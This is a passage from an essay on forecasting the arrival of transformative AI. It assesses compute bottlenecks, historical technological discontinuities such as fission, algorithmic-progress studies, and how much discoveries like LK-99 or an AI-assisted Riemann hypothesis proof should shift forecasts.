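The second cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. This memory uses about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary memory. If TSMC switched a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but each would need high-bandwidth memory too. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in spring 2026 that all three big memory makers had already sold most of that year's supply.

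Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, was one of the main bottlenecks in 2024 but has eased. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026. TechSoda considers memory the tightest constraint, while Chiam and colleagues think it is processor wafers.

Rental prices also suggest that chips are scarcer than power. The Economist found that the price of renting Nvidia's ageing H100 had risen by around 30 percent since November. If power were scarcer, owners would want to retire old, inefficient chips to free up electricity for new ones, and rents for the old ones should fall. Epoch AI said in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

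Power is a serious constraint, but companies have found ways around it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how companies that couldn't get grid connections quickly enough used gas turbines on site. xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

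Politics may make this harder. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States.

A gigawatt of AI computing capacity can cost $50 billion, and observers disagree about whether financing is the main constraint on building more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda.

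Chip supply could limit some companies while money limits others. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on most of the debt for Anthropic's chips if Anthropic stopped paying, and investors charged 5.75 percent on the largest portion of that debt. They charged 8.5 percent on the part without the promise, which was also last in line for repayment. A smaller company without such a backer may well run out of money before it runs out of chips to buy. Even the largest cloud companies were on course to be spending more on equipment and buildings by the end of 2026 than their operations brought in.

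The scarcest input changed in about two years, and a new material would take longer than that to reach data centres. So a forecaster has to guess which input will be scarcest when the discovery is ready for use.

### A superconductor, fusion power and optical chips

A superconductor that only saved electricity would do little to relieve a shortage of wafers and memory. Electricity makes up 7 percent of total costs, and AI chips use 40 percent of it, so eliminating their power use entirely would save about 3 percent of total costs. That is equivalent to less than three days of growth at the central rate. If power were the binding constraint, the 25-fold improvement in efficiency that Snowcap hopes for would be equivalent to between six weeks and ten months of growth, depending on how much less power the other equipment used and whether factories could make enough of the new chips. Superconducting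 cables might also carry more power along existing routes, which would avoid some of the ten-year wait for new transmission lines.

Cheap fusion power would advance AI by about a week if it made electricity free and changed nothing else. A fusion plant beside a data centre could also avoid the wait for a grid connection, but gas turbines already do that, so fusion would help only if it were quicker to build than gas or available where gas isn't. Its advantages would be clearer at a much larger scale. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and Epoch AI judged in a 2024 study that going far beyond that would take unprecedented effort. Gas on that scale would need new pipelines, and the turbines pollute the air nearby. Fusion could therefore matter a great deal if transformative AI needs several hundred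 gigawatts, but very little if it needs only what companies are already building.

Optical technology could help move data or do the arithmetic itself. According to the 2024 study, companies will probably be able to lay enough fibre between distant sites, so better links there would gain little. Better links inside a data centre may gain more. When Epoch AI fitted its model of running Kimi to real tests, the chips achieved 30 percent of their stated memory bandwidth and 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed. Some of the bandwidth is lost because of time spent passing data between chips, and optical links could recover part of that loss.

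Processors that calculate with light could ease the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, because optical circuits have much larger features and older factories can make them. These processors would still need fast memory, so in the Kimi example, making the arithmetic ten times as fast could at most triple the output, which would be worth a little over three months. While memory is this scarce, a way to make it from fewer wafers would probably do more for AI than any of these three technologies.

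## When a single result has changed a date

Nuclear fission is the best historical evidence that one discovery can bring a technology forward by years. In 1933 the world's leading nuclear physicist dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb in July 1945.

### From moonshine to the bomb

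The physicist was Ernest Rutherford, speaking to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him in full as saying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Some newspapers left out the qualification. *Splitting of the Atom* (Otago Daily Times, 1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

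Rutherford's qualified claim was right. In 1932 two of his colleagues had split lithium by firing protons at it. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the splits released. Building more of these machines would only have wasted more energy. Fission was therefore an enabling result, a discovery that makes possible something no amount of effort could achieve before.

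The speech bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London. He realized that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of the two could trigger another reaction, and so on. He applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. Neither beryllium nor indium did, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium breaks in two when neutrons hit it. In January Szilard cabled the Admiralty to say it should disregard his letter.

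Enrico Fermi was less excited. When Szilard sent word that physicists should keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that the possibility was remote, by which he meant about 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

The experiment that settled whether uranium gives off neutrons was cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium as a neutron source, and detected neutrons from the uranium on 3 March 1939. By April, groups in Paris and New York had estimated the average number per fission at 2 or 3.5. The correct figure is about 2.5.

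At 2.5 neutrons per fission, a chain reaction keeps going only if at least 40 percent of the neutrons split another nucleus, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. After a hundred rounds, 1,000 fissions per round would fall to about 80 if the share were 39 percent and grow to nearly 12,000 if it were 41 percent.

Reaching that threshold was a large engineering problem. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official history that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote for the US government, describes how it looked in 1940. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, so the lump has to be big enough, and guesses of the mass needed for a bomb ran from 1 to 100 kilograms. Impurities absorb other neutrons, so the materials could contain only a few parts per million of many elements. The United States had made no more than a few grams of uranium metal by then, and nobody knew its melting point.

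The most common form of uranium, U-238, also absorbs neutrons without sustaining the reaction. The useful form, U-235, makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Hydrogen was the only element whose forms had been separated on a large scale. Even with enough U-235, a bomb would need a reaction fast enough to release most of its energy before the material flew apart, and a way to keep the bomb from going off early. Smyth compares the gap between a controlled chain reaction and a practical use for it to the gap between fire and the steam locomotive.

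The discovery of fission was therefore one of many steps toward a weapon, and most nuclear physicists in 1939 assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee that autumn after a warning from Szilard and Albert Einstein, but according to the Nuclear Museum it had little money. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

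That money let the project pursue several steps at once, including two routes to the explosive. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated U-235. Reactors at Hanford in Washington state turned U-238 into plutonium, a new element that chemists could separate by more ordinary methods. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago had shown that a reactor would work by starting, controlling and stopping a chain reaction. Both routes succeeded, with uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the July test and the Nagasaki bomb.

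The ten-step model from earlier would have undervalued this discovery, because it assumes that work on every step is already under way. Nobody had a reason to purify tonnes of uranium or separate its isotopes before they knew about fission. Those later steps could only start after the discovery, so its timing mattered however many of them there were.

But the date also depended on the war. If Hahn and Strassmann had found fission three years earlier, the bomb would probably not have arrived that much earlier, because no government was likely to spend so much on it in peacetime. If they had found it three years later, the war would probably have ended before the bomb was built, and the bomb might have been delayed by much more than three years.

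### How often technology jumps

Fission is famous because its effect was so large, so it can't show how common such discoveries are. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps more systematically, examining 37 technological trends, and found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at once (Katja Grace, *Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020).

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, since updated) examines technologies that might have had discontinuities, or sudden jumps in some measure of progress. The researchers collected suggestions of such technologies, chose a way to measure each, and gathered historical records. They then extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and compared each new record with it. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. In one example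 from the report, the last record was 600 units five years ago and progress had been 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
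| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |

Grace warns that the work involved many judgments and some unreliable data, though she would be surprised if more than three entries on the list of ten changed. The *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump, for example, depends on how the earlier trend is drawn. Warship size had been growing at an increasing rate, and a curve that reflects this reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

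On average, each trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, and these jumps made up 14 percent of all progress. This rate is low partly because the records cover long periods when technology barely changed, and most of the jumps came after 1800. But the researchers chose trends they expected to jump, so technology in general probably jumps less often than these trends did. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet, the image recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

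Few of the ten events began with a discovery in basic science. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBCO did. The Paris Gun, by contrast, came about mostly because the German army was willing to sacrifice accuracy and explosive power for the psychological effect of shelling Paris from 75 miles away.

### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

The 1919 flight produced a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings without any sudden improvement in aircraft. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet. Aircraft speed and range improved over the next sixteen years, while ships still held the Atlantic record. When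 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Intercontinental missiles had to produce a jump because of the way they fly. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to be going fast enough at the start to reach its target. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that travels a distance R on the most efficient path covers the ground at a speed of

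√(gR/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, that is about 6,900 knots. The previous record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by an aeroplane in 1945. A missile that could cross the ocean at all would therefore be about 24 times as fast as anything before it. As Grace points out, anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

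These examples partly support the opposing view, because they show that an outcome can change suddenly after the relevant measure has barely moved for a long time. A smooth record is therefore weak evidence against a sudden change in what AI can do. But the examples don't show that a single discovery caused the change, because many improvements to engines, airframes and rockets contributed.

### A record is not the same as an effect

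A jump in one measure can also have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand, so its owners put it on the Atlantic route. It couldn't compete with faster ships there and lost money for years. The owners then sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

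The first Atlantic telegraph had a more useful purpose but was barely usable. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month and took eight years to replace, mostly because the project lacked support.

Important discoveries can also cause no visible jump in a trend. Penicillin transformed medicine, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treats. Doctors already had an effective, though unpleasant, treatment, and deaths had begun their steepest fall slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. A discovery changes less when an existing alternative already works, and this also applies to a new material competing with silicon.

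### Large and small steps in AI algorithms

Research on AI algorithms can test more directly whether single results matter, because an experimenter can remove one idea at a time and measure how much worse the system performs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well.

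Most of the improvements reduced the required computation by less than half, and their effects overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from moving to the transformer, would multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but using all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The transformer was different because its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it needed about 77 times less computation than the older LSTM design at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352 times less at the scale of 2023. Researchers made another scale-dependent gain, of 3.7-fold, by correcting a mistaken rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together contributed 2.6-fold.

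These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's 352-fold gain accounts for 72 percent of the explained progress (ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 0.72), or 88 percent with the corrected rule. The other gains multiply to about 9.5-fold in eleven years, or 23 percent a year. At that pace, a 77-fold improvement would have taken 21 years.

This is the best evidence from AI itself that a single result can have a large effect, but the large numbers are extrapolations. The biggest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than modern models, so a small error in how the advantage grows becomes a large one when extrapolated to modern scale. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. An earlier estimate by another group put total progress at 22,000-fold, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues can't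 attribute to a specific cause.

Research on the years since the transformer suggests that progress has been more gradual. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting small models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The data improved through repeated work on collecting and filtering web pages. Patel and Han think that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, and that changes in design mattered partly because they made very large training runs possible.

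*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) also attributes most of the gains to data, though Millidge saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives an example in which the gains from several kinds of progress multiply. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning the software to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8.

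The two sets of findings are compatible because Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Together they suggest that algorithms mostly improve through many modest gains, with a rare change of design that is worth more than all the others. Even the transformer took five years to lead to a hugely popular product, ChatGPT, mainly because companies first had to build much larger models, so its value depended on the supply of computing as well as the idea.

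### The case for one missing idea

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the brain, thinks AI needs another such idea and that its effect will be far more sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he argued that large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of algorithm to reach that level.

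Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure, and the instructions for growing the whole brain fit into a small genome. Yet the same design let people invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered.

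Byrnes expects this kind of AI to need very little hardware. One gaming graphics card might be enough to train an AI with human-level ability from scratch and run it at human speed. Once such a system could do impressive work that LLMs can't, he thinks superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. He estimates the calendar time at between zero and two years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

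He expects such a short gap because an AI that learned more as people do would have to work everything out from the beginning. LLMs learn mostly by imitating human writing, which gives them many abilities early but makes it harder to go beyond what people know. For the other kind of AI, most of the difficulty would come before it was useful, and whatever got it to human level would soon take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play.

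One objection is that if such a powerful idea existed, somebody would already have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies, but answered that some simple ideas take a long time to find, such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved at the time despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that its difficulty didn't mean a proof had to be complicated, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

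In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would probably use a large data centre to train a less efficient version that could automate much of AI research. He added that people might also combine early versions with LLMs, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Another reader pointed out that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm should be useful without the rest. Byrnes replied that a partial version might well be useful, but not for anything that LLMs can't already do.

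I find Greenblatt's objection the stronger one on the evidence from language models, since the transformer's advantage appeared gradually as companies scaled it up.

 That history says less about an algorithm that needs very little computation.

Others doubted that a new idea would come soon even if AI needs one, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, responds with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which estimates how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If nobody has matched the transformer in a years, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

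a / (a + t).

With a = 9, there is an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, a = 16 and there is a 25 percent chance within about five years. The rule is crude because it uses only one interval and nothing about the problem. It also gives no expected date, because very long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite.

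If a forecaster accepts this rule for the missing idea and allows two more years to develop it, the median wait is 11 years. Finding the idea today would cut that wait by nine years, to two. Alexander adds that a new idea could spread faster than the transformer did because companies have already built the data centres.

But the missing idea is an algorithm, and a new material could only make it easier to find, by improving hardware. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later, which would let many more researchers test ideas at that scale. More computing might also help because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

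### When one result matters greatly

The cases suggest four conditions under which a single result can greatly change a date:

1. It is the last piece missing, or the other work can't start without it.
2. It carries the technology across a threshold that it would otherwise reach much later.
3. It opens a route that is faster than the existing one.
4. It multiplies the binding input, the one whose shortage limits everything else, and fits existing production.

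Fission met the first condition, but no physics result clearly meets it for AI today. AI is still improving on silicon chips, and nobody has identified another material that it requires. This would change if progress stopped short of transformative AI because chips could not get any better.

A hardware discovery could make AI cheap enough to compete with human workers. Suppose AI could do a large class of jobs, but at ten times what people charge. Chips that did ten times as much work per dollar would make it competitive as soon as they were available. But if algorithms keep improving tenfold a year and chips by 49 percent a year, and running costs fall at the same combined rate, AI will become competitive in about ten months anyway. The job market might change suddenly, but the discovery would have brought that change forward by only about ten months. The discovery would matter far more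 if costs were about to stop falling.

Superconducting and optical processors could in principle bring transformative AI sooner, but they would have to overtake silicon first. A better brain scanner might help with whole brain emulation, though scanning was the last requirement to be met in only 8 percent of Sandberg's simulations.

The fourth condition is the easiest for a physics result to meet now, because AI companies are short of memory and processor wafers. If memory were the only shortage, a discovery that made high-bandwidth memory use as little wafer per bit as ordinary memory would let companies run three times as much computation. That is worth a little over three months at the central growth rate, but the shortage of processor wafers would reduce the gain.

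If such a discovery took nine years to reach a product, as giant magnetoresistance did, one announced today would reach the market in late 2035, when memory might no longer be scarce.

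## What a discovery tells forecasters beyond what it makes possible

A discovery can save time by shortening the work that remains before transformative AI. This is its causal effect, and all the savings calculated so far are of this kind. A discovery can also have an evidential effect, by giving forecasters reason to change their beliefs about how fast the rest of the work will go.

Suppose spectators expect a runner to take 50 minutes for each 10 kilometres of a 40-kilometre race, and she covers the first 10 in 40 minutes. She is ten minutes ahead, which is the causal effect of her fast start. If she can keep up that pace, she will gain another 30 minutes over the rest of the course, so the evidential effect is three times as large. If she had covered the first 10 kilometres in the same time by bicycle, she would still be ten minutes ahead, but spectators would have learned nothing about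 how fast she runs.

### How far to change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the right size of change for any piece of evidence. In words, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be more likely to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. The formula uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

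Suppose a forecaster gives a claim like the one about LK-99 a 2 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 2 to 98. To raise that to 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, the forecaster needs evidence that is about 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

That ratio is hard to estimate. Yudkowsky began *My current LK99 questions* intending to calculate it, but gave up on the numbers because he was too unsure of several important quantities. One was how much weight to give the flat-band calculation. Prediction-market odds had jumped when it appeared, and later crashed. A physicist who simulates materials replied that such bands occur in many materials that superconduct only at around 20 kelvin, and in some where another effect suppresses superconductivity completely. The flat-band calculation was therefore very weak evidence for room-temperature superconductivity.

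Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. In *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*, Saleem argued in early August 2023 that there was plenty of room for optimism, partly because there had been at least five successful replications, most of them with tiny samples. Suppose a scrap of material is four times as likely to rise off a magnet if it superconducts than if it doesn't. Five independent observations would multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and raise a 2 percent probability to 95 percent. But ferromagnetism can also make a scrap rise, and if it explains one such sample, it probably explains the others. The five observations would then be worth little more than one, and one observation raises the probability only to about 8 percent.

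### Expected and surprising advances

A forecast already includes the advances the forecaster expected, so only the surprising part of a result should change it. If next year's AI chip provides 49 percent more computation per dollar, in line with the recent trend, a forecaster who assumed that trend has nothing to revise. If it provides twice as much computation per dollar as this year's chip, the surprise is a factor of 2/1.49 = 1.34, which brings the forecast date forward by 27 days at the central growth rate used earlier. Counting the whole doubling as news would bring it forward by about two months.

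The same principle applies to discoveries that may never come. Suppose transformative AI would arrive six months sooner, on average, if a claimed superconductor is real than if it isn't. A forecaster who gives the claim a 2 percent chance should already have moved the expected date forward by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 months, or about four days. If a report then raises the probability to 25 percent, the further change is

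(0.25 − 0.02) × 6 = 0.23 × 6 ≈ 1.4 months.

Confirmation would bring the date forward by another 4.5 months, and refutation would push it back by 1.5 months. The forecaster gives confirmation a one in four chance, so these changes cancel out on average. Anyone who expects the next results to move their forecast in a particular direction on average should move it now.

The timing of a discovery also matters. Metaculus showed, alongside its question *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023), a 0.6 percent chance that anyone would use a room-temperature superconductor commercially before 2030, and a central date of 2052 for the discovery itself. Someone who shared those views and expected transformative AI in the 2070s had already assumed that engineers would probably have the material by then. A confirmed discovery in 2023 would have surprised that person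 mainly by coming about 29 years early.

### The betting on LK-99

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly the event's estimated probability. On 31 July 2023, the prices on two large LK-99 markets were within a percentage point of each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, Scott Alexander thought this suggested that the markets were working well. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) was much lower, about 10 percent, probably because it covered only the first attempt, while the markets covered any attempt.

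Four weeks later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander had changed his mind. The odds had fallen to between 5 and 10 percent, after reaching the 40s to 50s on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi. He concluded that prices had followed media excitement. The best physicists he knew had been very sceptical throughout, and on the play-money site Manifold the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records. The same excitement could push up every market at once, so the markets' close agreement in July was not evidence of accuracy.

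A Manifold employee who writes as akrolsmir also thought the site's main LK-99 market had been consistently too optimistic, though he recalled its price staying well below 40 percent. Twice as many people bet on LK-99 as against it, but those who bet against it staked about three times as much each. Manifold told investors that changes in the odds had become news, which brought more visitors to the site.

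The table below shows what a forecaster who copied these odds would have done, starting from 2 percent and using the earlier six-month figure. The last row uses Metaculus's final forecast of whether a peer-reviewed replication would succeed.

| Source of the odds | Probability | Change in the expected date of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket and Kalshi near their highest | about 45% | 2.6 months earlier |
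| Polymarket in early August, from Saleem | 26% | 1.4 months earlier |
| Markets in late August | 5 to 10% | 5 to 15 days earlier |
| Metaculus, final forecast | 0.1% | 3 days later |

These questions had different rules and deadlines, so their odds aren't strictly comparable. Still, even a forecaster who trusted the market's highest odds should have moved their date for transformative AI by less than three months.

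### Why early reports deserve a discount

The field's history gave traders good reason to start with a low probability. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs reported superconductivity at 117 kelvin in crystals of carbon-60. *Science* retracted the paper after an investigation found that he had fabricated data in a series of studies. In October 2020 a group led by Ranga Dias at the University of Rochester reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen superconducted at about 15 °C under very high pressure. *Nature* retracted that paper in September 2022.

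Dias's group made another claim in *Nature* in March 2023, for a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen at 21 °C and about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce the result by the time LK-99 appeared that July, and *Nature* retracted the paper in November. All of these papers had passed peer review, unlike the LK-99 preprints.

Some startling reports in this field have been right, including those of the copper oxide superconductor in 1986 and a superconducting compound of hydrogen and sulfur. The quality of the first paper can help to distinguish correct reports from false ones. A physicist commenting on *My current LK99 questions* pointed out that the 1986 paper made more cautious claims than the LK-99 papers did, on clearer evidence. Independent replication helps far more, because a false claim can easily lead to an exciting preprint, but several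 other laboratories will rarely measure zero resistance if the claim is false. A forecaster loses little by waiting a few weeks for those results when the material would take years to reach a data centre.

### One success and the pace of science

If LK-99 had been a room-temperature superconductor, as claimed, some people would have taken it as a sign that science in general was speeding up, and brought their AI forecasts forward for that reason too.

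People mostly hear about the successes, which weakens this inference. AI Impacts found about one large, clear jump per thousand years in each technological trend it studied. If a thousand trends, from batteries to cancer drugs, each jumped at that rate, someone who would be equally impressed by a jump in any of them should expect about one a year. Seeing one this year would be no reason to think the pace had changed.

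A forecaster who had singled out superconductors beforehand could learn more, but still not much. AI Impacts counted ten jumps of more than a century, so an eleventh would raise the estimated frequency of such jumps by about 10 percent. Large jumps made up 14 percent of all progress in the study, so the estimated overall pace of progress would rise by about 1.4 percent. In the model with ten equal steps, speeding up every step by 1.4 percent shortens the expected wait of 29.3 years by about five months.

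Even five months is too much, because it assumes, with little reason, that whatever produced the superconductor also speeds up work on algorithms, chip factories and power stations. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) describes luck as the main way physicists have found new superconductors for more than a century. A lucky find moves the field ahead once but doesn't make later progress any faster. Forecasters can also measure the pace of AI directly, from training runs and tests of AI systems, and once they have, a result about a mineral adds almost no information.

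A discovery is better evidence that more will follow when it came from a method that researchers can use again. If a new technique had led to LK-99 and then to three more superconductors in a year, forecasters would have had good reason to expect more materials soon. They would still have needed a separate reason to expect better algorithms.

### Two superconductors found with machine learning

A discovery made by AI is the main exception, because it is evidence about the technology whose arrival forecasters are trying to predict. The strength of that evidence depends on what the AI did and how surprising its success was.

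The two materials Albu Mustaf and colleagues describe are compounds of ruthenium and boron, one with yttrium (YRu₃B₂) and the other with lutetium (LuRu₃B₂). The ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons that theorists consider promising for superconductivity. Calculating from quantum mechanics whether a material will superconduct takes a lot of computing, so the team used machine learning to screen a family of these compounds quickly and kept the slower calculations for the promising ones. People then melted the pure elements together with an electric arc and cooled the samples almost to absolute zero.

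Both materials superconduct, YRu₃B₂ below 0.81 kelvin and LuRu₃B₂ below 0.95 kelvin. The more careful calculations had predicted 1.88 kelvin for one and about 3.3 kelvin for the other (the paper is inconsistent about which is which), two to four times the measured temperatures. The screening had also passed over LuRu₃B₂ at first because its calculated crystal vibrations suggested it might be unstable when cold.

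The success was not very surprising. Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), in *YRu3B2*, made the yttrium compound independently and found that it superconducts below 0.63 kelvin. They were following up a different machine-learning study, which had predicted 2.1 kelvin, but were also interested in the crystal structure itself. They note that chemists had reported superconductivity in close relatives in 1980, including one with thorium in place of half the yttrium. A chemist who knew that work might well have tried the all-yttrium compound without a computer's help.

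Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that machine learning will greatly speed up the search for superconductors. Suppose also that the chance of a success like this one is 60 percent if it will and 40 percent if it won't. The second figure is high because related materials already superconduct. By Bayes' rule, the success raises the 25 percent to 33 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the 60 and 40 percent have to be fairly close because the related materials explain the success so well.

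Albu Mustaf and colleagues show that machine learning can help choose which compounds to make. They don't give a success rate, which would require making many of the predicted materials and counting the failures. The screening also didn't have to find a new family of superconductors, or one that works at a useful temperature. The machine learning was a specialised tool inside a search that people designed, so its success has little bearing on whether a general AI system could run a laboratory.

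### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

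The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has almost no causal effect on when transformative AI arrives, because nobody needed it to build such AI. It matters much more as evidence, because few people expected it so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

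Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI is on a fast track. The forecaster gives a proof by the end of 2026 a 34 percent chance if it is and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. The overall probability of a proof is then 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 10 percent, the same as the experts' figure. If the proof arrives by then, the probability of the fast track rises to (0.25 × 0.34)/0.10 = 85 percent. If transformative AI would come five years sooner on the fast track, the expected date becomes (0.85 − 0.25) × 5 = 3 years earlier.

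Yudkowsky, quoted in Understanding AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it in advance, so the proof also avoids the problem of choosing a striking result in hindsight. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts the proof among hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September, including a weaker version of the hypothesis that an OpenAI model proved in October. Anthropic had also reported an earlier result about Riemann's function, which Claude found while attempting to prove the hypothesis. Forecasters who had already revised their views after those results had less reason to revise them again in November.

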